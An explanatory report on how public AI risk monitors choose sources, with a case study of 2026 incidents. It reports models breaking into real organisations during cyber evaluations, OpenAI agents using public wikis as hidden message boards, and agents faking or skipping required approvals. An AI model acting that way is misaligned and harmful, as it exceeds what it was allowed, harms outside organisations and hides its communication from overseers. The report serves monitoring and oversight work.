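# Choosing sources for public AI risk monitoring: fixed source lists and open searches

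## How public monitors choose sources, and where events get lost

Public AI risk monitoring tracks the harms and dangers of artificial intelligence using information that anyone can read, such as news articles, company announcements, court filings, research papers and social media posts. A monitor may be one person with a reading routine, a volunteer database or an automated pipeline. It collects reports and turns them into records of events. Most of these events are AI incidents, meaning that they implicate an AI system in harm, though databases differ on whether near harm counts.

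People with quite different jobs rely on the results. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in government, finance and insurance, consulting, research and civil society. They wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. Insurers can use the same information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) builds an incident index, partly from a public database, to compare incidents with AI usage. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) mention forecasting as another use in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

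Policy researchers use the counts to argue that a problem is growing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) says that incidents continue to rise, citing 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built from volunteers' submissions. A footnote adds that such monitors indicate a rising pattern but don't give a complete picture. Whether the counts indicate a rise in incidents at all depends on how the catalogue finds them.

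### Why monitors depend on public sources

In aviation, specialist teams investigate accidents in detail, and the US National Transportation Safety Board hosts the results in a public database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how that model inspired the AI Incident Database. The AI database has no comparable investigation teams, so its editors work from what journalists and others have already published. In March 2025 it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Developers hold much fuller data about their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse records that stay inside a company, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out.

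Laws that require companies to report could close part of this gap. So far these laws are narrow, and most of the information reported under them is not public.

The European Union's AI Act contains two such duties. Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report to the EU's AI Office. A serious incident, as Sidhu and colleagues set out, means one of four things:

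- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the high-risk duty, companies have 2 days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

Much of this is not yet working. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed its core rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and that the Commission had yet to publish final guidance on high-risk incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues say that the reports go to different parts of the EU system and that nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish them. The July amendment may make the reports slightly less scattered, since it sends some straight to the AI Office, as Orrick's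 *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

California's Senate Bill 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, which the law defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An ordinary voice-clone scam does not qualify, and neither does a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must instead send the Legislature and the Governor an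 anonymized, aggregated summary each year, starting January 1, 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. It uses California's definition and sets a 72-hour deadline, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting mandate anywhere else as of May 2026, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois has since enacted one. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Reporting duties there rely on channels borrowed from other regulatory regimes, and only 22 percent of all the AI provisions they coded are in binding law. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California presented a recommendation to expand incident reporting,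 but it is not yet law.

### Fixed lists and open queries

Anyone outside the agencies that receive these reports has to rely on what others publish, and so must choose what to read. A fixed source list is a set of sources, chosen in advance, that a monitor reads regularly, such as the news pages of five AI laboratories, the preprint server arXiv and two wire services. An open query is a search by keyword, concept or plain-language question that can return items from sources nobody chose in advance. For example, a news search for "chatbot lawsuit" may return a story from a regional paper the searcher has never heard of.

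A fixed source list misses every event that its sources do not cover, even if others report it widely. An open search can reach those other sources, but it misses reports that use words the searcher did not think of, and it returns a lot of irrelevant material.

In practice the two methods overlap. Every query runs against an index, the collection of documents it can search, and somebody chose what went into that index. A news database includes some outlets and leaves out others, and a social media platform's search box covers only that platform's posts. A news query is therefore something like a filter on a very long fixed list. Monitors that use fixed lists also filter them, because nobody logs everything a wire service sends out. An editor, a keyword rule or a large language model (LLM) picks the items that look relevant, and that choice reflects somebody's idea of relevance. The AI Incident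 Database mixes the two methods because its volunteers work in different ways. Most submit articles they happened to read, while some run keyword alerts and searches.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of all relevant events that a monitor finds. Precision is the share of the items it collects that are relevant. The two can differ widely for the same monitor.

Suppose 100 relevant events happen in a year. A fixed list yields 45 items covering 40 of the events, and an open query yields 600 items covering 60. Both methods find 25 of the same events. One item per event counts as relevant, and every other item, including duplicates, is surplus.

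| | Items to read | Events covered | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 45 | 40 | 40/100 = 40% | 40/45 = 89% |
| Open query | 600 | 60 | 60/100 = 60% | 60/600 = 10% |
| Both together | up to 645 | 40 + 60 − 25 = 75 | 75/100 = 75% | about 12% |

The query has better recall than the list, but it misses 15 events that the list catches. A monitor that dropped the list would lose those events and have 45 fewer items to read. Dropping the query instead would lose 35 events and leave 600 fewer items to read.

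The query's 10 percent precision is also ambiguous. Its 540 surplus items might have nothing to do with AI harm, or they might be nine more articles about each of the 60 events. In the second case, the search terms are fine and the monitor needs deduplication, which merges several reports of one event into one record.

A working monitor can measure its precision by checking its own items, but its recall is harder to measure because it has no complete list of events like the 100 in the example. Both methods miss 25 of those events. A longer source list or better search terms might find some of them, but others may have left no public trace.

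### Six stages between an event and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people who live in certain postcodes.

Events can be lost at **detection**, when a harm occurs that somebody could notice but nobody does. A rejected applicant, for example, sees one rejection and not the pattern across applicants. Operators with full access to their systems miss things too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

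**Attribution.** Somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure. The applicant may well blame a clerk, or their own finances.

**Recording.** Somebody creates a record, and it survives. In the example the lender eventually replaces the system, and nobody ever formally names the pattern.

The choice of sources cannot help at any of these first three stages, because there is no document for a monitor to find. The monitor can invite affected people to report directly, as some databases do, but it is then creating records as well as selecting them.

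At the disclosure and reporting stage, the record reaches someone who reports it. The choice of sources determines whose disclosure is enough for a monitor to find the event, though that choice can't make a lender's employee talk. A monitor that reads only newspapers has to wait for a journalist to cover the event. One that searches court filings can find it once someone sues, and one that searches social media can find it once a user posts about it.

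**Capture** is the stage where the database picks up the report, and the one that source choice directly controls. If a local paper covers the postcodes, a fixed list can capture the story only if it includes that paper. An open search can find the story only if the index includes the paper and the search terms match its language.

**Scope.** To be included, a report must fit the database's definition. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs an automated monitor of world news, defines incidents as events that have caused harm and files events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as hazards. Adding sources doesn't change a definition, although it may bring in more borderline cases to judge.

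Losses compound across the stages. If half of all events are detected, half of those are attributed and half of those are recorded, even a monitor that finds every recorded event will capture only one in eight of all events.

Mengesha and colleagues sort events by their chance of getting through:

- **High:** acute, dramatic harm with an obvious AI cause and vocal, English-speaking victims. A US chatbot produces a shocking output that goes viral, and the company issues a statement. A self-driving car is in a fatal collision and a regulator investigates.
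- **Moderate:** harm that people detect and record, but that meets friction at attribution or disclosure. Algorithmic bias cases that go through the courts belong here, along with incidents that surface in academic surveys, and terrorism-related incidents that authorities suppress for national security.
- **Low:** slow, diffuse harm to marginalised or remote people, with little institutional record. The credit-scoring model is the example.

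A public monitor can miss most events of a given kind. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which an AI system encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm or suicidal thoughts among US users. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025. A few of these describe whole groups of cases, so on the most generous reading the entries cover about 110,000 instances. Extrapolating from OpenAI's published figures, the researchers roughly estimated that there were 4 million such conversations. Even if that estimate is much too high, the database would still cover only a small fraction of them.

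### Selection effects and raw counts

The events that monitors miss mostly differ from the ones they record, which makes a low recall more harmful. Several research groups report selection effects in news-based data, meaning that the way events are collected makes them differ from events as a whole. Databases that rely on the media overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news coverage favours novel, emotive stories with measurable harm, and so probably passes over technical incidents in which nobody dies. Selection also affects the record of what happens after an incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which draws on 9,705 news articles, notes that lawsuits, regulatory orders and settlements are more often public than other responses.

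The effect also applies to any ranking of harms. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents that involved children. Sexualization was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 cases. The researchers caution that this ranking reflects what gets publicly reported. Dependence on a chatbot develops in private and rarely produces a single event that anybody could report, so its low count is weak evidence of how common it is. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, so these counts do not cleanly measure each source's coverage, but the gap does suggest that someone who read only one of the two would have worked with a very different collection.

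Trends are harder still. A raw count, Mengesha and colleagues write, mixes at least three things: reporting propensity, which is the chance that an event becomes publicly reported once it has happened; exposure, the amount of AI use in which the harm could occur; and the frequency of harm per use. As a simplified formula:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × reporting propensity

Incidents rose from 233 to 362, an increase of 55 percent. The count could rise by about that much even if harm per use fell by 40 percent, provided that exposure doubled and incidents became 30 percent more likely to be reported (2 × 0.6 × 1.3 = 1.56). If exposure and reporting had both stayed flat, the same increase would mean that harm per use had risen by about 55 percent. The count alone cannot distinguish these cases, so Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure independently.

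It is not even certain whether AI incidents are becoming more or less likely to be reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two opposing pressures on the AI Incident Database. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The paper offers only a suspicion that the second pressure is stronger, which would make the recorded rise in incidents too small.

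The share of published reports that a monitor captures also affects its count. The formula assumes that every report reaches the database, but a source list or search query captures only some of them. If that share stays constant, the count is lower but its trend doesn't change. If a monitor adds ten sources in March, or rewrites its search terms, the count can jump in April even though neither events nor reporting has changed.

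## A fixed list of laboratory pages, arXiv and wire services, tested on the 2026 security-test incidents

People who follow AI risk through a fixed source list tend to choose the websites of the big AI laboratories, arXiv, and the wire services Reuters and AP. A series of incidents in 2026 provides a fair test of this list. AI developers and the British government were measuring how well models can hack, and some of the models targeted real organisations outside the test. These incidents should be among the easiest for the list to catch, because they were dramatic and involved some of the most closely watched companies.

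### What each source publishes, and who decides

A laboratory's website carries product news, research posts, incident reports and system cards, which describe how the developer tested a model. The laboratory decides what to publish and when. System cards usually come out when a model launches, so they are a poor guide to unreleased models or to anything the developer learns later. Two laboratories have started to fill that gap. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour outside its system cards, with criteria for what it reports and when. The same month, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally.

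arXiv hosts papers that researchers post themselves, mostly before peer review. Moderators check that a paper is scholarly and in the right subject category, but they don't check its results. New papers appear five days a week. It is a good source for experiments on models and for studies of incident databases, and a bad one for news. None of the incidents below reached the public there first.

Reuters and AP sell their reporting to other news organisations, and their editors decide what deserves a story. Both agencies relay announcements quickly. OpenAI disclosed its six incidents on September 16, and AP's story, published by ABC News as *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), has the same date. Other websites also republish the agencies' stories. A Reuters report on Meta appears on the website of The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, and two Reuters exclusives about OpenAI appear on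 the website of Euronext, which runs stock exchanges. Somebody who reads the wires directly sees each story once, while an open search may return many copies that have to be merged.

### How each incident became public

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to report, on July 16, that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own. An open search for AI-driven intrusions could have found the event on July 16, while a reader of laboratory pages would have waited until July 21. But a record based only on the first report would not have named the developer.

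OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on July 23 and found three incidents the next day. On July 27 it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, and on July 30 it published its findings. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything. A news search could hardly have found break-ins that the victims didn't know about, so the laboratory's page came first.

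Anthropic's page was again the first source on September 9, when it disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The company's July review of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the incident because it left out a set of test runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then screened 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no other case as severe. Even a company with full logs can have the familiar recall problem that comes from searching an incomplete index.

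The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, discovered its own incident on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI published its *Incident Report* on August 4 on its own website, which a list of laboratories, arXiv and wire services does not include. A wire story could have alerted readers who followed only that list. Without one, someone who read only Anthropic's pages would have found the case by August 31, when the company discussed it in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some traces were public before AISI's report because people on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had openly challenged one agent's contribution. Anyone who found those traces would still have had to work out that they came from a government test.

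For the Meta breach, the wire services did better than the laboratory pages. The first report seems to have been The Information's subscriber-only exclusive, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the breach on August 5, according to Gold's CNN story, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) has the same date. There was little primary text. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called what Meta had put out "very brief and vague", and Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would issue a full retrospective after investigating. The OECD's automated news monitor, which runs an open query, has two records of the breach, both dated August 6: *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026)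 and *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026).

Google's three break-ins happened in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that the relevant laboratories had heard about the problem in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. The Journal is not on the list, but *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, is also dated September 18, and The Indian Express ran the story too. An open search would therefore have given a reader the news at most a day earlier than a wire service. Neither would have found it in the roughly seven weeks between Irregular's notice and the Journal's story.

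| Incident | When it happened | Public by | First public source | Was the list first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | July | July 16 | Hugging Face | No. OpenAI's page followed on July 21 |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April onwards | July 30 | Anthropic | Yes |
| UK government test | July 25–28 | August 4 | AISI | No, unless it includes government testers |
| Meta, one incident | Before August | August 5 | Apparently The Information | No. Reuters had it by August 5 |
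| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | September 9 | Anthropic | Yes |
| Google, three incidents | May | September 18 | Wall Street Journal | No. Wire copy followed within about a day |

All of this became public within about nine weeks, but the events go back to January. The disclosures came close together partly because companies had started looking for such incidents. A monitor that plots incidents by publication date will show a surge in the summer of 2026 that is partly old cases coming to light, so it needs to record when each incident happened as well as when it became public.

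Whoever maintains the list also needs to decide what counts as one incident. Anthropic's four incidents comprise seven test runs, four of which hit the same organisation. AISI reported one incident and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in it, across 10 runs. Google's three incidents each involved a different company. Adding up the headline numbers would mix organisations, runs and actions.

### A case that began with an open search

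Every incident in the table became public because a company, a victim or a tester disclosed it, or because a journalist found out. Outsiders searching the web found a related case, which nobody has described as a security test. In late August Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were looking for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents when they found a German-language wiki for programmers on which agents had made more than 15,000 edits. Seetharaman and Satter first reported the case for Reuters on September 4, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents were OpenAI's and had been using the wiki as a message board since May. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet.

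More sites turned up almost at once. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, took the published data and had his AI agent search for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. On September 9, Satter and Seetharaman reported more than ten undisclosed sites in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a volunteer group then counted at least 14, while OpenAI had acknowledged only the wiki.

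Somebody who read only the fixed list would still have learned about the wiki on September 4, because the researchers took their findings to Reuters. If they had posted the findings on a personal blog instead, that reader would have had to wait for a wire service to report them. The agents' pages had been public since May, so the right open search could have found them more than three months before the Reuters story.

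The volunteers' results are rougher than what laboratories publish. Most of their finds consist of a handful of posts, and Axios notes that much of the material has no independent confirmation and that most of the new sites have not been linked to a company. A monitor that wants to attribute incidents to developers would have to leave many of these finds classified as "possible".

### Laboratories that disclose more look worse

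When laboratories decide what appears, a count of incidents per laboratory partly measures how hard each one looked and how much it chose to publish. This is disclosure bias. In simplified form:

published incidents = incidents × share the laboratory finds × share it publishes

Suppose laboratory A has 10 incidents in a year, finds 8 of them and publishes all 8. Laboratory B has 20, finds 5 and publishes 2. The public record then shows four times as many incidents at A as at B, although A had half as many. Leaks and victims' reports reduce this distortion but don't remove it.

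The 2026 record has this problem. After Google confirmed its cases, the record showed four break-ins by Anthropic's models, three by Google's and one by Meta's. OpenAI's count depends on whether it includes its models' use of exposed login details for accounts on a few other services, which the company added in a July 28 update. These numbers should not be read as a ranking, because Anthropic had screened 481 million transcripts and published the result, while the numbers for Google and Meta come with no comparable figure.

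Disclosure affects how people classify an incident as well as whether they hear about it. On July 30 Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the model's behaviour. By September 9, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models showed two forms of misalignment: they interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and they were reckless. Xinhua reported that Google did not consider its model's behaviour to be misalignment. Google may well be right, but Anthropic held roughly the same view in July, before its longer investigation. A database that codes each case from the company's latest statement would record misalignment only for Anthropic.

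Risk reports can have the same effect in the press. In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the dangers of its own models, including an unreleased one that its staff were using heavily. Axios covered the assessment in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A laboratory that publishes no such assessment gives reporters no material for that headline, so it would get a better score from a monitor that rates companies by the tone of their coverage.

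One way around the problem is to compare models tested by the same outside organization. AISI ran its challenge 43 times with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and published its findings for both. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine Mythos runs (21 percent) and one Sol run (3 percent). This is better evidence of a difference than any count of company disclosures, because neither company chose what to include. It is still weak evidence, because most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent, since later agents found and used instructions that an earlier one had left.

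Laboratories also publish incomplete accounts. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that OpenAI "should share far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more widely at this kind of agent activity but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation.

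Outside reviewers sometimes see evidence that the public can't, and can at least report whether it matters. METR did so in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. By comparison, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where the report noted otherwise, METR redacted nothing else from the companies that was important to its conclusions. A monitor should look for such a statement before treating a public document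 as complete.

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had cited an unnamed source who described "real concern" among researchers. Neither company is likely to post its employees' private views on its website, and arXiv doesn't cover them, so a reader of the list depends on a wire service picking them up. Anonymous accounts are evidence of what some insiders believe, and a forecaster might reasonably give them some weight, but they would be a poor basis for adding an incident to a database.

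### How a source list goes stale

A list is a guess about where news will come from, and the guess gets worse with age even if nobody touches the list.

A source on a fixed list can change what it accepts. On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. It was struggling with the number of such papers, many of them written with generative AI. The change did not affect ordinary research papers, but much of what a risk monitor takes from arXiv is surveys of known harms and arguments about policy, which now have to wait for acceptance or be posted somewhere else. A monitor that saw fewer position papers on AI risk in 2026 could easily mistake the effect of this rule for a loss of interest in the subject.

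Laboratories have also been moving their research to their own sites. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work, which studies what happens inside a model, in an online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and shorter safety studies on a separate Alignment Science blog. Its July incident report came from a team that has its own website section and newsletter. A list entry for Anthropic's news page therefore covers less of the company's output than it did a few years ago. A monitor has to keep checking which pages its entries cover, for OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic.

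The bigger problem is that a fixed list misses organisations nobody thought to include. Hugging Face, AISI and Nightingale each had important information about the 2026 incidents before any laboratory published it, and only Hugging Face was familiar to most people outside the field. The clearest example is Irregular, which ran the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. According to Xinhua, Irregular had published a report of its own before Google's confirmation. Anthropic named the company on July 30. A monitor that added Irregular to its list that day and asked who else used its tests would have had good reason to expect more cases, though it might not have known they would involve Meta and Google.

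A fixed list can also miss new developers. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion into its systems with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, because commercial American models kept refusing to process the attack data. A list of five American laboratories leaves out Z.ai. Adding its website would solve only part of the problem, because anybody can download GLM-5.2 and run it on their own machines, where Z.ai can't see what they do with it. The first report of an incident involving such a model will usually have to come from a victim or a researcher.

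Updating the list whenever an important event first appears elsewhere can remedy its gaps, but it can also create false trends in the counts, as monitors of conflict and disease found long before AI monitors existed. The list's maintainers therefore need to date each change and keep the old list.

### What the list does well

Still, a reader of the list would have done reasonably well in 2026. Anthropic's incidents appeared there first, and most of the others followed within days. The list also supplied better material, because its primary sources included a measure of exposure, which incident data rarely does. News stories about Anthropic's July disclosure could report three break-ins, but the company's own post also gives a rate of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure is 10 runs out of 122, or 8 percent. The two rates are not comparable, since AISI deliberately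 gave its agents internet access and most of Anthropic's runs presumably never got online.

A fixed list also turns up little irrelevant material. Laboratory sites mix safety reports with announcements about customers and partnerships, but an editor can skip the announcements at a glance. The process is also repeatable, because two people who read the same pages for the same week will see the same documents. A search engine may rank or index things differently from one day to the next, so an editor can't expect last month's query to return the same results today.

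Repeatability depends on the pages staying the same, and they often change. OpenAI added dated updates to its July 21 announcement on July 28 and 29, at the same address. The additions include the accounts on other services and the fact that the unreleased model was a research prototype the company never meant to release. METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report also went through two versions, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the second. Someone who read either document only on the first day has an outdated record and no way of knowing it.

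Other edits carry no date or notice. A page-change tracker finds them by saving copies of a page at intervals and marking the differences between one copy and the next. A fixed list suits this method because the pages to track must be chosen in advance. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that scrutinises AI companies, built a tracker called Watchtower for their safety policies. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a set of voluntary commitments made to the Biden administration. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. A news search could have found that story only after somebody had compared the old and new pages. Small nonprofit projects can lapse, so a monitor that relies on such a tracker should check the date of its latest entry. Saving its own copies of a few dozen pages every week also takes little effort.

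## The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor: a concept query over world news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) starts from every story that an international news database has tagged as being about AI, so it does not need a list of sources named in advance. Large language models then classify which of these stories describe an incident or a hazard. On December 5, 2026, AIM's front page showed about 19,660 entries and described AIM as an "automated media discourse monitor". That description is fair because an entry records that news outlets covered something, and the OECD does not independently verify what they reported.

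### The index under the query

AIM's stories come from Event Registry, a platform that collects news articles from around the world. It groups articles about the same real-world event into clusters, which it calls "events". It also tags each cluster with concepts, such as a company, a place or a technology, and AIM receives only the clusters tagged with AI concepts.

The OECD's pages give different figures for how much news the monitor covers. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts it at over 150,000 articles a day. The OECD's post launching AIM cites 150,000 news *sources* and over one million stories a day, while its *Event Registry data* page refers to over 150,000 *English* articles a day. All three could be roughly right if a million stories arrive daily and about 150,000 of them are in English, in which case the methodology page just omits the word "English".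 The difference matters to readers who want to know whether AIM covers other languages. It probably does, since an entry from December 4, 2026 on insider trading in China quotes the Chinese slang term for the practice.

The million stories a day that AIM draws on are still a selection, because somebody has decided which outlets qualify as what the methodology page calls "reputable international news outlets". AIM doesn't search court filings, regulators' decisions or company websites. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion on its own site on July 16, and AIM's earliest entry about it appears to be from July 20. The OECD plans to add court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and a form for direct submissions.

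Choosing a different index would change what a monitor finds. *Two Tales of the World* (2016) compared Event Registry with GDELT, another database that monitors news worldwide. It found stark differences in how many articles and sources the two had indexed, but extremely similar geographic coverage. The comparison is ten years old, and both databases may have changed since. Still, it suggests that a second news index could add many articles without adding much from the countries that the first one neglects. The similarity is also weak evidence that either index is complete, because both could share the same gaps and there was no full record of world news to check them against.

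### How a thousand clusters become ten entries

AIM has used its current pipeline since November 2024. The pipeline runs daily on clusters that are one to four days old, which gives outlets time to publish and Event Registry time to group their articles.

The first step retrieves clusters with AI-related tags, including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "generative AI", "self-driving car" and "facial recognition". Concept tags are less strict than keywords because an article can get one without using a particular phrase, but the article must still make clear that AI is involved. If a local paper reports that a bank's "new system" keeps refusing people from certain postcodes, the story may not get an AI tag, in which case no later step can recover it. The tags also retrieve a great many stories about AI products, investments and share prices.

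Next, a small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, processes Event Registry's summary of each cluster and discards clusters that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. This order saves money, but clusters that the smaller model wrongly discards never reach the larger one. Both models work from a summary at this stage. If a long article about a hospital's new software mentions a misdiagnosed patient only near the end, the summary may leave the patient out.

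Because so few clusters qualify, even a low error rate can make a large share of AIM's entries wrong. According to the methodology page, AIM analyses about 1,000 AI clusters a day, which result in around 10 incidents or hazards. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 deserve an entry, and that the models keep all of those but also wrongly keep 1 percent of the other 990. AIM would then publish about 20 entries, and about half of them would be wrong.

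The OECD gives no precision or recall figures for the language models. It reports that the classifier they replaced scored 89 percent precision and 90 percent recall on a validation set of a few hundred examples. Those figures don't transfer to live news, where relevant stories are far rarer than in the test, though the test's irrelevant examples were deliberately difficult.

After classifying the cluster, the models classify each article in it, this time from the article's own text. The cluster then takes the most common label. If AIM has labelled a cluster as an incident but the models classify two of its three articles as hazards, the cluster becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies as either, AIM drops the cluster. This is a sensible check on the summaries, but it favours whatever most outlets chose to emphasise. If one reporter found an injured person while nine others wrote about the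 risk of injury, AIM would label the cluster a hazard. Republished agency stories could make this worse if each copy is counted separately.

Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, then writes the entry's title, summary and details such as the country, the type of harm and who was affected. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet. AIM picks the articles by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries, so that American papers don't automatically displace a leading Kenyan one. However, a small local outlet with better information may not make the top three. AIM writes the summary only once, when it adds the entry. A correction published the next day can be added to the entry's list of articles, but the summary won't change.

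To merge duplicates, AIM turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of existing entries. The measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The result is close to 1 when two summaries have nearly the same meaning and near 0 when they have little in common. AIM retrieves the 10 closest existing entries, and o3-mini determines whether the new one belongs with any of them. The model can wrongly merge two similar voice-clone scams in the same city, or fail to match two very different accounts of one accident. During a burst of coverage, more than ten existing entries may be similar, and if the right match is the eleventh closest, o3-mini is not given it.

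The last rule is that AIM adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

The volume of AIM's final output is also uncertain. Further down the same methodology page, the OECD states that AIM detects an average of 30 incidents and hazards a day, three times the earlier figure. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, a report on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, gives a monthly count of 435 at the start of 2026 and an average above 300 over the preceding months. Those counts equal roughly 10 to 15 a day, so the earlier figure of 10 fits better. The higher figure may count entries before AIM merges them. Either way, AIM is much larger than the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025.

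### A count of incidents, logged as an incident

On August 29, 2026, AIM filed news of another monitor's count as one AI incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects posts on X in which users report losing control of AI systems, had counted over 300 cases in July, nearly twice as many as in June.

AIM's generated explanation for the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* mentions "injury to persons via cyberattacks" and describes the harms as direct and significant. Some of the 300 cases may well have been serious, but they also include agents that faked an approval or skipped a required one, which need not have hurt anybody. AIM's models made a single classification based on text about the total. Given 300 separate articles, they might have classified some as incidents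 and others as hazards, and dropped the rest.

This is a composite story, meaning a single piece of news that combines several events. Composite stories distort a count in several ways:

- One entry can stand for hundreds of events, so adding up entries does not add up harms.
- Any of those events that made the news separately may also have an entry of its own, and would then be in the data twice.
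- The entry has the date of the news story. In this case AIM recorded July's events at the end of August.

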